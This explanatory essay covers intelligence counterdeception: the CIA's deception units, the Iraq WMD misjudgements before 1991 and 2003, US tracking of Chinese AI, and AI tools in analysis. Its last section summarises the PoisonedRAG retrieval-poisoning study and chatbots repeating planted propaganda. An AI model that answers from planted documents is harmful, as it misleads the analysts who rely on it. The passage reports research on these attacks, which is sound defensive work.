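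The CIA set up its first unit on the subject in 1982, with fewer than ten analysts. In 1984 it gathered about 75 officials and experts to debate whether Moscow practised strategic deception against the US. Bruce, who reported on the meeting, sorted them into "believers", "non-believers" and "agnostics", and thought that few if any changed their minds. In 1985 the CIA began a seven-day course, and the intelligence agencies produced a two-volume estimate of Soviet deception.

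Most of this disappeared within a few years of Casey's departure. The CIA broke up the unit, moved its analysts to other work, and later dropped the course. James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared this to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. He revived the effort under a new committee for all the agencies. In 1998 the agencies completed an estimate of deception by ten states, and in 2000 they completed a strategy. A graduate program trained more than 750 people from 2002 to 2015.

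Bruce thinks the revival of counterdeception peaked in the early 2000s and had nearly ended within a year or two of the 2002 intelligence failure on Iraq. He gives three reasons. Counterdeception did not fit neatly into any department, because it involves collecting information, analysing it and catching spies. Managers also decided that every analyst should be a deception analyst, so nobody had to be an expert. And deceptions are rarely discovered, so terrorism and wars always seemed more urgent. An analyst who finds a deception also embarrasses colleagues who fell for it, as happened with the fire at Rabta.

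His case for rebuilding the discipline draws on a study of eight American intelligence failures. He found that successful denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. These figures show that concealment matters when intelligence fails, but not how often concealment succeeds, because he chose only failures. He was also defending work he had spent much of his career on. Still, his account of repeated neglect is persuasive, because the organisation charts and training courses he describes came and went with the directors who supported them.

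### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American analysts knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but they missed most of what it was doing to get them. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned, the target list at the start of the war had two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20 connected to the program.

Iraq's largest effort used calutrons, machines that separate the kinds of uranium with powerful magnets. The US had used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had then largely abandoned them as inefficient. Analysts were watching for more modern equipment, and few expected a country to use a method the Americans considered obsolete. Iraq also concealed the plant at Tarmiya by supplying its electricity through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away, so an analyst looking at the buildings would not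 have seen the heavy power supply that such a plant needs.

International inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre twice a year without finding the secret work. The evidence came after the war, from an Iraqi defector. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

Analysts of Iraq's weapons programs had too little suspicion and too narrow an idea of what to look for. They learned from these mistakes that Iraq could hide a large program from satellites and inspectors. Iraq confirmed this in 1995, when it admitted much more about its biological weapons after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected.

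### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They estimated that it had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. They had little direct evidence, and in their written estimate they blamed this on Iraqi denial and deception, saying "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts."

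After the invasion, Charles Duelfer led the American search for the weapons. His 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had got rid of its biological weapons soon afterwards. Searchers found only some old chemical shells from before 1991. Duelfer thought that Saddam hoped to restart some weapons programs once sanctions ended, and that he had let others believe he was armed, partly to deter Iran.

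| | Before 1991 | Before 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts believed | Iraq was far from enriching uranium on a large scale | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program |
| What was true | Iraq had a large, secret enrichment effort | Iraq had no stockpiles and no active nuclear program |
| How they read missing evidence | There was little to find | Iraq was hiding it |
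| What Iraq was hiding | A weapons program | Mostly old materials and records, and its leader's security arrangements |

In 2005, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had started by assuming Iraq was armed, had come close to demanding proof that it was not, and had explained away evidence that did not fit.

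The commission's account of the chemical weapons shows how this happened. Satellite photographs taken in 2002 showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used similar trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts concluded that it was moving them again. But trucks like these also had ordinary uses, such as carrying water to fight fires. Activity may have seemed to increase because the United States had begun to photograph the depots more often.

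The main source on biological weapons was an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, who described laboratories on trucks. German intelligence kept American officers from questioning him properly before the war, and many of the reports that seemed to support his story added little. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up, and Iraq had not planted it. The story suited what his listeners already believed, and a service looking for Iraqi deception did not examine him closely enough.

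Iraq's own behaviour contributed to the error. In 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons that it should have surrendered to inspectors and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. A 2006 CIA study, *Misreading Intentions*, concluded that when Iraq became more open after Kamel's defection, its new admissions convinced outsiders that it was still hiding something. The study also observed that a state's reputation as a skilled deceiver strongly influences everyone who later assesses it.

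Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have changed their main conclusion. Saddam had owned such weapons, used them and lied about them, and few people could think of a good reason for him to risk his rule to protect weapons he did not have. Jervis criticized analysts for not saying how much they relied on this reasoning rather than on evidence, and for not asking what they should have seen if Iraq was armed or what would show that they were wrong.

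Between November 2002 and March 2003, United Nations inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Suppose an analyst began with a 90% belief that the weapons existed, and gave inspectors a 50% chance each month of finding them if they did. After four months without a find, her belief should have fallen to 36%, because 0.9 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.056 and 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.1) ≈ 0.36. If she thought Iraq could hide the weapons perfectly, her belief would have stayed at 90% however long the inspectors searched.

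Before she learns the result of a search, an analyst therefore has to estimate how well the rival could hide what she is looking for. If she raises that estimate each time a search finds nothing, no evidence can refute her theory that the rival is hiding something, and she will keep believing it even if it is false. Heuer's advice carries some of this risk. He warned analysts not to reject deception merely because they had seen no sign of it, since a good deceiver leaves few signs. But he also said they could reject it after a systematic search had found nothing.

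Bruce comes close to the same error when he writes that gaps in knowledge about priority targets are nearly always the result of successful denial. The biggest gap in 2003 arose because the weapons did not exist. By his own account, American expertise in deception was near its peak when the agencies made this mistake. More experts would help a service only if they were as ready to rule out a suspected deception as to confirm it.

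### How well does the US track Chinese AI?

The theory that China has a secret AI lead could become impossible to refute in the same way. A believer can say that China's weak public models are a disguise, that it has hidden its chips and that its companies admit to being behind because Beijing told them to. Each claim is possible, but someone who believes all three should be able to name a discovery that would count against the theory, such as evidence that government laboratories depend on foreign models.

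American officials have mostly faced the opposite criticism. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, said that DeepSeek's R1 had caught the intelligence agencies "off guard" and that they were doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress. He said they had penetrated few Chinese technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (July 2025). More spies might reveal what a company plans, but the agencies didn't need them to learn about R1, because DeepSeek had already published most of the important facts.

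Someone also had to understand what DeepSeek had published. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had told officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. A leading company knows useful things about the frontier, but it sells to the government and has a stake in what officials believe about its lead. An agency without its own specialists cannot easily check such a claim.

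In 2024 the head of a new US intelligence office for emerging technology said the agencies were "very short" of business expertise, according to The Washington Times (2024). His office was trying to work out how to measure technology as a source of national power. Analysts can misjudge this even when no one is deceiving them, because of the methods they use. Ding (2023), a political scientist who testified to the Senate, argued that assessments centred on new inventions had overestimated Soviet science after the Second World War because they neglected how slowly inventions spread through the Soviet economy. An analyst who counted only China's breakthroughs might make the same mistake.

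Two steps the American government took in 2025 may help analysts detect deception. In July the Trump administration ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how fast American agencies and their rivals were adopting AI. In September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and found that they trailed the American models it tested. The center ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the company could not alter the models during the test, though it could still have held back a better one.

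According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the annual US threat assessment gave AI far more space in 2026 than in the previous two years but left out disinformation. Cuts may also weaken the agencies' ability to detect deception. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40% and shrink its centre on foreign influence operations.

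Congress has focused on the quality of analysis. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires five intelligence agencies and offices, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, to survey their analysts at least once a year for two years. The surveys will cover whether analysts see bias or political pressure in their work, and which kinds of report suffer most. This is a sensible response to the problem behind Team B and Iraq, since analysts who feel pressure to find a threat will find it convenient to suspect deception. But the surveys measure perceptions, and analysts who share a bias may not notice it.

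In May 2026 the Senate's intelligence committee voted 14 to 3 for a bill that would let intelligence staff work temporarily at technology companies and bring the experience back. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the bill would also write into law the agencies' analytic standards, which tell analysts to describe how good their sources are, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The committee also wanted faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, so that officials could share secrets with them. A specialist with a clearance could tell an analyst whether a claimed training method is plausible, which can't be determined from a satellite photograph.

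None of these measures recreates the specialist units that Casey and Woolsey built. The bill would also move the National Intelligence University, which used to host the graduate program in deception, to the Defense Department's university. The committee noted that many questions about its money, staff and students were still open.

### Do AI tools help the deceiver or the analyst?

Analysts already use AI to get through more material. The CIA uses it to sort, translate and transcribe, and its OSIRIS system summarises public information with a large language model (Ewbank, 2024). In 1998 the US had satellite pictures of Pokhran that nobody examined in time. Software that compared each new picture with earlier ones could have flagged which to open first.

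These tools also make mistakes that resemble deception. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent gave false information in about 8% of its answers in the company's own tests, according to Hindustan Times. British agencies try to prevent such errors by having one program find reliable documents and a language model answer from them. But a rival could plant false documents for the program to find. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They knew which questions to target, while a foreign government might have to guess what analysts would ask.

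The results of attempts to influence AI systems through the open internet are disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues found such claims in only about 5% of answers in a study published later that year. They thought the chatbots mostly used the network's sites when reliable sources said little about a topic. Reliable sources also say little about secret weapons and AI projects.

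Fake images and recordings are now easier to make than to recognise. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies of how well people tell AI-made media from real media and found an average accuracy of about 56%, barely better than chance. Automatic detectors do better on the examples they were trained on, but Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of publicly available detectors fell by roughly half when tested on fakes collected from social media. Neither study tested intelligence officers, who can also check where a file came from and whether other sources support it.

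Software that detects lies could also make an intelligence service too suspicious. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise false written statements, which it did about two-thirds of the time. People judging for themselves were reluctant to accuse others of lying, but those who asked for the model's opinion usually followed it when it made an accusation. In intelligence work, most accusations might be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports are plants, and that a tool flags 80% of the plants and 10% of the genuine reports. It would flag 80 plants and 990 genuine reports, so about one flagged report in 13 would be a plant. An analyst who discarded every flagged report would lose a tenth of the genuine ones.

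The Senate Intelligence Committee encouraged the agencies to evaluate tools that assess risk from a person's voice when they vet staff and informants. The agencies should be cautious, because the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that there was little scientific basis for detecting lies from stress in the voice. The committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* calls for agencies to test their AI systems in real-world conditions and decide in advance when to retrain or retire them. The 2027 bill would fund research into what happens when a rival's AI systems interact with American ones.

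No published experiment has tested whether AI helps a deceiving state more than the intelligence service it is trying to deceive. The studies suggest that the deceiver gains most where evidence consists of words, pictures and recordings. Garbo and his case officer needed years to write 315 letters for 27 invented sub-agents, and a language model could draft as many in a day. But it could not have told them which letters Berlin believed, which they learned from decrypted German messages. Analysts probably gain most where they have more genuine material than they can read, such as customs records, satellite pictures and scientific papers. Chip deliveries and power supplies are still much harder to fake than documents, so analysts studying a rival's AI program should give more weight to physical evidence if they expect more forged text.
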